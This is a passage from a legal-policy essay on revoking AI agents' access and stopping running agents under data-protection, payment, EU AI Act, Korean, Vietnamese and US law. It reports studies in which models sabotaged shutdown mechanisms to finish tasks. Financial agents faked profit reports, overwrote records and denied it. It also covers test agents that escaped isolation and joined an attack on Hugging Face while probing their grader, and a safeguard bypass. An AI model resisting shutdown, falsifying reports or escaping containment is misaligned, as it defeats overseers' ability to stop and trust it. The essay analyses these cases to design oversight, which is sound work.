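Authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Under the Restatement, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the email cancelling the meeting had reached the traveller's inbox at 9:40, a human assistant who read it would have had no authority to buy the flight ten minutes later. The traveller's AI agent could read the same inbox, but its tokens would still have worked. The principal's death also ends authority once the agent has notice of it. A program with a standing permission might keep renewing subscriptions for months after the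 death, which is a good reason to give permissions an end date.

### The inbox and the calendar

Data-protection law comes closest to requiring a "disconnect" button. Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If the traveller could connect her inbox with one click, the firm could not require her to write a letter to disconnect it. Article 15 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies to offer a convenient way to withdraw consent. Under both laws, withdrawing consent does not make a company's earlier use of the data unlawful.

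The two laws differ on the data a company already holds. Under the GDPR, the traveller can demand that the company delete her data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. The Chinese law requires the company to delete the data without being asked once she withdraws consent. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may only store the data and keep it secure.

Both rights apply only when consent is the legal ground for using the data, and often it is not. A travel firm can say that it must read a traveller's calendar to carry out its contract with her, which both laws accept as a separate ground. She then has no consent to withdraw and has to end the contract instead. The rights also cover only the use of personal data, so exercising them does not cancel a hotel booking, and a company could comply fully while leaving a payment token active.

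Withdrawal is harder to carry out once an agent has spread the data among several companies. The AEPD suggests that organisations relying on consent consider a quick way for people to change their minds at any time, including about particular services. A person might let the agent send her travel dates to hotels but not to advertisers. This requires the organisation to record which data went where. Iglesias's law-firm note, *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, likewise stresses that the organisation in charge must design and document its data flows.

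### Why these rules do not add up to a general duty

Agency law lets the traveller end an authority she has given, but it does not require the travel firm to provide a way to do so. Payment law applies to banks and licensed payment firms, and covers individual payments more than an agent's overall access. Data-protection law requires a way to withdraw consent, but only where a company relies on consent. The OAuth standard describes a working mechanism for withdrawing access, but services do not have to use it.

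The best argument for a revocation duty in existing European law is probably that the GDPR also requires appropriate security and systems designed to protect data, and an old token that still opens someone's inbox is a security weakness. But a regulator or court would have to decide that a particular product needs a revocation function for this reason, and the duty would still not cover permissions that involve no personal data.

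A 2024 rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows what a specific duty could look like. It covers apps that collect customers' bank data. An app would have to make withdrawing permission as easy as granting it, pass the withdrawal on to the bank and to others that had received the data, and ask for permission again at least once a year. A federal court blocked enforcement in October 2025 while the bureau reconsidered the rule.

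A new European regulation on payment services does not yet apply. As the European Commission proposed it in 2023, it would require banks to give customers a dashboard to see and withdraw the continuing permissions they have given to other payment firms. Both texts concern access to financial accounts, so neither would help the traveller disconnect her inbox. The Zhejiang University draft and the American AI AGENT Act would cover agents as such, but neither is law.

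### Revocation by somebody else

People other than the user may also have good reason to cut off an agent's access. Under the OAuth standard, an authorisation server may cancel tokens to counter a security threat, and programs must be able to handle losing access at any time. For example, a bank that sees an agent's token being used from an unusual location at night can cancel it without waiting for the customer to respond.

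When an employee loses a laptop, a company may have to cancel her access to dozens of services at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed a common way for a security tool or a company's login system to ask a service to cancel all of a user's tokens. The user would then have to log in again before the service issued new ones. This would cut off agents that the employer did not know about, provided they used the employee's tokens. It would also disconnect her other programs and interrupt harmless tasks. The proposal was an early draft with no official standing, and the February 2026 version expired in August.

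Whoever receives requests to withdraw an agent's authorisation has to check who is making them. Otherwise, vandals could switch off other people's agents. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore let a program cancel only its own tokens, and warn that attackers could flood the cancellation address with requests to overload the server.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires providers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours if the company has disabled the marking of AI-generated content. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* also requires these providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems create, and to require by contract that licensees keep the systems able to do so. ComplianceHub reports that the duty to revoke has applied since 2 August 2026,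 after an amendment postponed the original date of 1 January.

The 96 hours begin when the provider discovers the change, so a licensee could use the altered system for months if nobody noticed. Revocation ends the licensee's legal permission but may not stop the system from running. The provider can cancel the licensee's access key if the system runs on the provider's servers, but it can't switch off a copy on the licensee's own machines. The state can fine a provider 5,000 dollars for each day of violation and can ask a court to order the licensee to stop.

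SB 942 is a useful precedent because it sets a deadline, which China's May Opinions do not, and places duties on both licensor and licensee. But the California duty protects the marking of AI-generated content and gives the user no role. SB 942 would not require any revocation if the travel firm's agent emptied the traveller's bank account but still marked its images correctly. Its four-day deadline would also be far too long for revoking a payment token.

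### Advice from data-protection authorities

On 27 October 2026 Spain's AEPD followed its guidance for organisations with *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, ten recommendations for individuals. It advises users to give an agent only the access a task needs, such as one folder or one calendar, and to let it read but not change or delete. Users should also review the agent's connections regularly and remove those they no longer use. The AEPD advises against "always allow" permissions unless the user really needs them and understands their scope.

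The recommendations also explain that deleting a chat, deleting something from the agent's memory and removing a connected app have different effects. Asking the agent to forget something is not a reliable substitute for using the provider's own controls. The agent does not control information it has left with a booking site or shop, so the user has to contact each company to have it deleted. If the traveller disconnected everything at 10:02, the airline, the hotel and the car service could still have her passport number on file.

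*AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the tenth recommendation is to learn how to halt the agent and revoke its access before the need arises. The AEPD also lists what providers should offer, including permissions that users can understand, a history of the agent's activity and an immediate stop. The list is advice, so the AEPD can fine companies for breaching the GDPR but not merely for omitting a recommended feature.

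Permissions that expire are probably the most useful part of this advice, because they work even if nobody notices a problem. If the traveller's permission had covered one trip and lapsed at midnight, a forgotten token could not have been used to book her a car the following week. Short permissions bring more requests for approval, which are a minor inconvenience for a single trip. For an agent that sorts email every morning, a read-only permission lasting some weeks may be the better compromise.

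## Stopping a running agent

Withdrawing an agent's permissions leaves its program running, and the program can still use any access that nobody has cancelled. A termination function ends the agent's operation. To be useful, it has to prevent all new actions, including those of sub-agents on other companies' servers. It should also cancel pending actions where there is still time and list the rest so that someone can deal with them. The agent should then stay stopped until an authorised person restarts it, and the records of its actions should survive. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

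### From a pause to a withdrawn model

A "stop" control can do several things. Pausing an agent suspends its work but keeps its plan, memory and permissions, so it can continue where it left off. Ending a task abandons one piece of work, such as booking a trip, but lets the agent continue with others, such as sorting email. Ending the agent shuts down its program and stops all its tasks. Withdrawing the model disables every agent that depends on it, regardless of who runs the agent, unless the agent can switch to another model.

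A pause suits a traveller who wants a minute to think about a fare. It is easy to undo, but after a long pause the agent may resume with out-of-date prices and calendar entries. Ending a single task is harder, because the provider has to know which sub-agents and pending orders belong to it. A provider that does not track them can only shut down the whole agent.

Withdrawing a model affects people unconnected with the problem. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users. Perez recounts that the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A business whose agent ran on Fable 5 had to switch models or do without the agent for up to 19 days, even if the agent had been working properly.

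### Six places to halt an agent

An agent's program and its model usually run on different companies' servers, so no single switch stops the whole agent. Perez identifies six places where someone can intervene. Halting the agent at any one of them leaves something running or leaves earlier orders in effect.

| Place | Who typically controls it | What a halt there stops | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
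| The model's output | Model provider | New requests from the model | Requests already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Use of that tool or service | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program | The model, sub-agents elsewhere, and any new copy of the program |
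| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to everyone those servers serve | The program, and the tool calls it has issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | In theory, all computing on those chips | Programs on other hardware |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | All equipment on that supply | Programs elsewhere, and orders already sent |

Suppose the traveller's agent has paid 620 euros for the flight and is about to reserve the hotel. The travel firm runs the main program, and a sub-agent on another company's server handles hotels.

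If the model provider refuses to answer the program, the agent cannot plan its next step. But if the model has already returned a request to reserve the room, the program can still send it. The program might also switch to another company's model if its developers set one up as a backup.

If the travel firm cuts only the agent's connection to the hotel's website, the agent could still email the hotel. The firm would do better to cut all the agent's connections at once. The model could then keep generating requests, which would cost the firm money, but none of them would have any effect.

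Shutting down the travel firm's server ends the main program but does not stop the hotel sub-agent. The sub-agent may complete the reservation with no program left to report it to, so the traveller could owe money for a room she does not know about. Servers are also often set to restart programs that stop unexpectedly, and the firm would have to turn this setting off.

The model provider could shut down the servers that run the model, but these usually serve many customers, so other people's trips would also be left half-booked. Intervening at the processors would be even less selective. Export controls determine who can buy advanced chips but not what the owners do with them. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a licence. This might help against a dangerous system that its operator refused to stop, but it is unsuitable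 for stopping an agent that is about to book a hotel.

Cutting the power stops everything in the data centre and may corrupt the logs needed to check whether the agent had sent the hotel order. The flight stays booked because the airline keeps its own records elsewhere.

When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, they coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez treats this channel as another place to intervene, beyond those listed, because groups of agents depend on their means of communication.

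The order of the steps matters too. For the half-booked trip, the travel firm should probably block payments and bookings first, then stop the sub-agents and collect their final reports, and only then end the main program. No instrument in Perez's survey sets out such an order. Perez proposes that the companies involved agree on an interruption plan before they deploy an agent, and that the plan bind everyone whose help would be needed to stop it.

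The EU AI Act offers a possible starting point by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Perez objects that this provision does not specify what the companies owe one another when a system must stop. But the Act also requires providers to make high-risk systems stoppable, so a provider could reasonably insist that the agreement cover a supplier's help with stopping.

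### The "stop" button in Article 14

That requirement is in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act. It will cover the recruitment agent from the earlier example but not the trip-booking agent, which is not high-risk. The EU's amending regulation postponed the requirement without changing its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

The system must be "provided to the deployer" in a way that enables certain people to oversee it, so the provider has the duty to supply the stop button. An employer that turns another firm's agent into a recruitment tool takes over this duty, although other companies may control the model and the program. Perez points out that the duty can thus pass to the party less able to stop the system.

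The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The recruitment agent might have a stop control on its dashboard, for example, and come with instructions for the employer on how to suspend its company email account. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement the measures that providers specify. However, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, so a provider can narrow the gap by writing the stop procedure as an instruction instead of a suggestion.

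Only the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" may press the button. The employer chooses them, and they must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A trained human-resources manager could stop the recruitment agent, but a rejected candidate could not. The article also gives public authorities no access to the button. It "enables" the manager to stop the agent but doesn't specify when she should. Another article requires the deployer to suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

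The manager must be able "to intervene in the operation" of the system "or interrupt" it. Read literally, "or" might let a provider offer a way to correct individual rankings but no way to halt the agent. Recital 73 of the Act, which helps to interpret the article, makes this reading less plausible. It says the overseer should decide whether, when and how to intervene or stop the system, and she can make that choice only if both options exist.

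The interruption must work through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". A dashboard control or a typed command would probably qualify. The article sets no time limit, but a support request that the provider answers the next day would not qualify, because it is too unlike a stop button.

It is less clear what has to come "to a halt". Suppose the recruitment agent is rejecting 200 applicants when the manager notices that it has marked down everyone who took a career break. It has sent 120 emails, and another 80 are waiting in the email service's queue. If the button halts only the agent's program, the email service will still send the other 80, and people will continue to receive wrongful rejections.

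### What counts as a safe state

The requirement that the system halt "in a safe state" should presumably rule out that result, but the Act does not define the phrase. Older technologies show what a definition might involve. Perez describes machinery standards that distinguish cutting the power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine winds down before it loses power. An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. The plant's designers define the safe state beforehand and install sensors that trigger an automatic shutdown if, for example, the pressure gets too high.

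A provider could do something similar for the recruitment agent. In a safe state, no emails would leave the queue, no interviews would change, the applicants' files would be intact, and the manager would have a list of who had been told what. Stopping the agent would not undo the 120 wrongful rejections it had already sent. The European Commission's text deals with these separately in Article 14(4)(d), which requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. A halt could therefore be safe even if someone still had to write to the 120 people and reopen their applications.

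A safe state is harder to define for the trip-booking agent, because it depends on why the traveller wants to stop. If her meeting has been cancelled, the safest course is to buy nothing more. If she still plans to travel but has noticed the agent reading private emails, an immediate halt could leave her with a flight and nowhere to sleep, so she might prefer that the agent first reserve a refundable room. A provider could offer two controls, one that stops the agent at once and one that lets it finish the current booking first. The immediate control should always be available, because users should not have to rely on a malfunctioning agent to finish a task.

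Neither control would cancel the flight. It would usually be better for the provider to give the traveller the booking reference, the fare conditions and the deadline for any refund than to add automatic cancellation. Cancelling would be a new action with a cost, and an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor choice to make that decision.

### Can anyone follow an agent closely enough to stop it?

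Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumption that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. Agents may act faster than anyone can read, and several may interact at once. A kill switch works only if people have anticipated the events that should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations. The system cannot be returned to an earlier safe state if the agent has done something irreversible. The agent's provider also needs detailed information about the underlying model, but the model's developer does not have to disclose enough of it.

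The point about triggers applies mainly to automatic switches. A manager with a button doesn't need a list of triggers, but she needs to notice the problem in time. She can recognise a suspicious pattern in the rejections without knowing how the model ranked anyone, and software can help her notice it sooner. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026) by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, whose monitor detected 94.7% of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps in advance. This is encouraging, but an agent may take four steps in a few seconds, so the monitor might have to pause the agent before calling the manager.

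Article 14 is also worded more flexibly than the objection implies. The overseer must be enabled to act "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider of the recruitment agent might therefore have it hold all rejection emails until the manager releases them in a daily batch, instead of expecting her to follow every step. She could check the batch for patterns and still use the stop button before the emails were sent.

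This is a good answer on the choice of method, but it does not excuse a provider whose system nobody can control. Under the same wording, a more autonomous system in a riskier setting needs stronger measures. The phrase "when technically feasible" limits only the duty to build measures into the system. It does not limit Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use.

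Nannini and colleagues read the duty strictly, arguing that a provider must be able to show that oversight took place, not just that the design allowed for it. This would require a record of each proposed action, the person notified, her decision and the outcome. On this reading, if nobody can effectively oversee a recruitment agent, its provider may not sell it for recruitment once the duties apply. The objection would then be a reason to keep certain agents off the market, and not necessarily evidence of a flaw in the article.

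### The draft European standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements that engineers can test. A draft standard on human oversight came out on 7 August 2026. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

The table of contents in the German standards body DIN's edition of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists several of the difficulties above, including the time available to react and the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention. The draft also divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. This supports the flexible reading of Article 14, since the last two do not require anyone to watch the system constantly.

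The draft has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for "safe state transition". The word "transition" suggests a shutdown in steps, as in a chemical plant, rather than just cutting the power. None of the headings mentions agents or coordinating a stop across several companies, so the recruitment agent's provider may still have to work out for itself what to do about the queued emails.

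The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Complying with a draft does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Logging also matters for stopping an agent, because someone has to establish which of its actions took effect before the halt. Until the standards are final, providers can consult a non-binding practical guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

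### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", whatever people used the models for. Article 14, by contrast, concerns systems that deployers use for sensitive purposes. Perez explains that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 covered the training of a model, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

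The bill was clearer than Article 14 about what had to stop, and it covered training, when a model has no deployer yet. It also required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down. But a full shutdown would not have stopped a copy that someone else had downloaded and was running independently. The definition of full shutdown also didn't cover the tools and accounts through which an agent acts. If the developer had shut down the model behind the trip-booking agent, a hotel reservation the agent had already sent would still have gone through.

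SB 1047 would also have required developers to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, shutting down a model that someone had misused to attack a bank might also stop agents that a water company and a hospital ran on it. The bill did not settle whether the risk of disruption should outweigh the risk of leaving the model running.

This choice would be less painful if essential services could survive a shutdown. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, such as enough to assess emergency patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. This would be expensive, since staff would have to keep practising work that agents normally do. But without such a fallback, models become harder to switch off as they become more useful.

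### What companies have promised

Company policies contain little about stopping a model already in use. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that they provide for delaying or withholding development or release. None commits the company to designing systems that can be interrupted while running. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused internal activities involving the model that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

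Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 goes somewhat further. It requires developers to describe how they would return a system to an earlier version and turn features off, including how long each step takes to reach every endpoint. Article 14 has no equivalent requirement for this timing information, which would be valuable to a customer. An employer that knows a shutdown takes ten minutes can decide whether the agent should be allowed to send 200 emails in five minutes. However, the requirement to describe these capabilities presupposes that they exist.

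As Perez notes, the standard lists discontinuing a system as only one of several options. If evidence shows that a system is not fit for a particular use, the developer must fix the problem, remove that use from its customer material, or discontinue the system. A developer could therefore stop advertising an agent for recruitment without shutting it down. Like the three safety frameworks, the standard is company policy, not law, so Microsoft can change it.

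### Systems that act against a stop

A capable system may resist interruption because it cannot finish its task once switched off. Perez cites *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish an assigned task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the researchers put that command in the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's.

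These figures do not measure how often a booking agent would resist, because the tests were artificial and the models Perez names from them date from 2025. Perez contrasts them with *The Shadow Self* (2026), in which Chen Chen and colleagues used realistic, harmless scenarios and found resistance to shutdown in about 16% of cases. This was one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehaviour they tested. Even 16% would be far too high a failure rate for a safety device, so stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

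For this reason, Perez argues that a stop must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. The travel firm can meet this condition fairly easily if a separate service holds the payment keys and the agent cannot access that service's settings. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act similarly calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Agents can also stop too readily. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The identity of anyone giving a stop command should therefore be checked by something other than the agent.

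Identity checks can be dangerous in a physical emergency. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account, the child can't log in to stop it. Perez proposes that equipment operated by an agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use. Anyone should be able to turn off the oven in front of them, but only an authorised person should still be able to stop an agent remotely or restart it.

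### Delaying what cannot be undone

Stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already completed, even if the stop works perfectly. Perez therefore proposes that the law require a delay between an agent's instruction and any irreversible effect. A bank transfer would not settle immediately, a deleted file would remain recoverable for a time, and a message would stay in an outbox until it was released.

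In the earlier timeline, the traveller withdrew the agent's permission one minute too late to stop the 310-euro hotel payment. A ten-minute delay before the order reached the bank would have saved her the money. The travel firm could add this delay without any change in payment law, by holding the payment in its own system and notifying the traveller.

Unlike an approval request, a delay lets the action go ahead unless the user objects. This spares her from approving every purchase, but it protects her only if she sees the notice in time. She may also lose the last hotel room to another guest while the payment is on hold. Perez would limit mandatory delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. A delay makes sense for deleting a mailbox or transferring someone's savings, but not for buying a 3-euro bus ticket or calling an ambulance.

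Records need protection too, because an agent that can edit them may damage them before anyone intervenes. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026) by Yida Lu and colleagues, which Perez also cites, financial agents under threat of dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied doing so. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Under Perez's proposal, individuals would also be entitled to usable copies of their critical medical and financial records, stored where no agent can reach them.

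The agent's activity log should also be kept where the agent cannot rewrite it. Otherwise, nobody can rely on the log to establish whether the travel firm's agent sent the hotel order before the stop. Among the American proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model and its operating data when an authority orders a stop. Copies of the calendar and log would let the traveller restore a deleted calendar and prove what the agent had bought, but they cannot retract an email or recover a payment.

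## Who may order a stop, and how often AI systems are stopped

A provider may be able to stop an agent reliably but decide not to. A halt power lets a public authority decide instead. South Korea and Vietnam have given their authorities such a power over running AI systems, while EU authorities act mainly by taking a system or model off the market. The United States has no AI statute of this kind, though in June 2026 its government used export controls to force the withdrawal of two models. Halts of any kind are rare, and in about four out of five recorded incidents of AI harm the system was not stopped.

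### Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization dates from 2020, before today's AI agents. Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. This power would cover a hospital agent that was raising patients' drug doses to dangerous levels, but not an agent that was emptying a traveller's bank account, because that harm is only financial.

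Article 60 does not require anyone to build a shutdown function. The Minister of Science and ICT may recommend one, but developers can ignore the recommendation, and a provider without the function might then argue that it has good cause for not complying with a request to stop. Perez also points out that any central agency can make the request but none is responsible for preparing for it, so it is hard to see how the power would work in an emergency.

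Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, does not fill this gap. It requires companies to manage the risks of their systems and, for high-impact AI, to assign people to oversee them. If an investigation finds a breach, the minister can order the company to end or correct it. Such an order might eventually take a badly supervised hospital agent out of use, but an investigation is too slow to protect a patient who is receiving the wrong dose. The act mentions emergency shutdown only in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

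Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for serious incidents more clearly. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to put it right. The responsible state agency can also require a temporary suspension or a recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act.

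Under Article 35, systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can have such a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Oddly, this lets the authority act against a hospital agent that predates the law before anyone is hurt, while Article 12 lets it act against a newer one only after a serious incident.

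### What EU authorities can order

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market-surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, must order a company to correct an AI system, withdraw it from the market or recall it if the system breaks the Act's rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. If it does not, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing technical documents.

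A recall can stop the copies of a product that customers already use, which withdrawing the product from sale does not do by itself. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that deployers already have. An authority could therefore eventually have a discriminatory recruitment agent switched off at every employer that uses it, although the authority could not press the agent's stop button itself.

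If the EU finds a national authority's measure against a non-compliant AI system justified, every member state must act against that system. If the system complies with the Act but is dangerous, the European Commission decides only whether the national measure was justified, and other member states need not act.

These powers will have little effect on agents for now. The duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and until then an authority can fault a recruitment agent only for breaking one of the few rules already in force. Even after that, the powers may not cover the trip-booking agent, because a wasted hotel payment does not endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

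Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission act against the general-purpose model an agent runs on, by requesting that the model's provider restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A withdrawal would disable agents in Europe that depend on the provider's servers, but not copies of the model that others had already downloaded.

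| Enacted power | Who can use it | When | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, informatisation act, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Korea, AI act, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a breach | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Responsible state agency | Serious incident | The running system |
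| Vietnam, Article 35 | State AI authority | Risk of serious harm, during the transition only | Systems that predate the law |
| EU, Articles 79 to 83 | National market-surveillance authority | A dangerous or non-compliant system | Sale of the system, and its use through a recall |
| EU, Article 93 | European Commission | Supervision of general-purpose models | Availability of the model |

China's regulators can also order a generative AI service suspended under the 2023 measures.

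An authority can use any of these powers only if it learns of the danger. Perez found that most AI laws rely on the regulated company to notice a problem and judge how serious it is. Under the EU AI Act, companies usually have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 after a death, and two in the most severe cases, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also specifies who must tell whom, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

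### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of security organisations and infrastructure companies could use, but with classifiers that screened requests and passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply and withdrew both models from everyone.

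The government justified the directive by saying that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic itself had decided that the unrestricted model was unsuitable for general release, so a method of reaching it through the public version was a serious matter. Waiting for an attack would have defeated the purpose of the directive. But the government disclosed no specific national-security finding and published neither the directive nor its legal basis.

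Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Whether the withdrawal was justified depends mainly on how much the bypass exposed. If the bypass unlocked only what people could already get from a competitor, the withdrawal protected very little and cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. If it unlocked most of Mythos 5's capabilities, a few weeks' interruption was a small harm by comparison. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's complaint about the process is therefore stronger than its complaint about the result.

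An export control was also poorly suited to this problem. It restricts who may receive a technology, but the concern was what the model would do for anyone who knew the trick. The directive affected all users only because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality in time. A company with better nationality records might have complied and still left millions of Americans able to exploit the same weakness.

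No AI law authorised the directive. An executive order signed a week earlier had invited developers to give the government early access to their models, but stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest and on the basis of voluntary agreements.

Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Perez compares this with the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, when a public directive set out the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Airlines could plan around those conditions, but businesses whose agents ran on Fable 5 had no similar document to consult.

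Other American authorities have stopped AI systems under general law. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The FTC made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Neither precedent would help much with a malfunctioning booking agent, which needs no permit and may not have broken any law. Deletion is also hard to check, because a model is easy to copy and an outsider may not recognise a retrained version, so the FTC relied on a sworn statement from Everalbum.

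### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create the first American power designed specifically to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. A company would have to comply if it offers such a system to others, either by running it or by building it into its own product, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer of the model behind the trip-booking agent would probably have to comply, but a small travel-software firm would not.

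The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from generating any output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The ability to suspend a particular pattern of use is the most useful for agents. If criminals were using a model to break into hospitals, the company could block that activity and leave other customers' agents running. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

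After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to take any of the four steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to comply and confirm that it had done so, and the department would then check by audit or inspection. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the data recorded while it ran). Without these, investigators might be unable to work out why an agent had misbehaved. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to 20 million dollars a day.

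A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If it received no answer within five days, the request would count as refused. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company that had fixed the fault would have no defined way to return its system to service.

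The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text of the bill, however, the Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has already occurred, so a credible warning is not enough. The demonstrated bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, since nobody had shown that the model itself had done anything wrong.

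Second, covered incidents include more than catastrophes. The definition covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars of damage, but also interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the last of these might cover an agent that bought a traveller a 25-euro insurance policy she never asked for. The proportionality requirement should prevent a nationwide shutdown in such a case, but it would be better for the definition to exclude it.

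The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need this exception because they deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the exception creates a difficulty with the incident that drew attention to the bill.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that the bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident it called "unprecedented". OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Perez, drawing on the later investigations, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. They also reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outside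 investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer that graded them worked.

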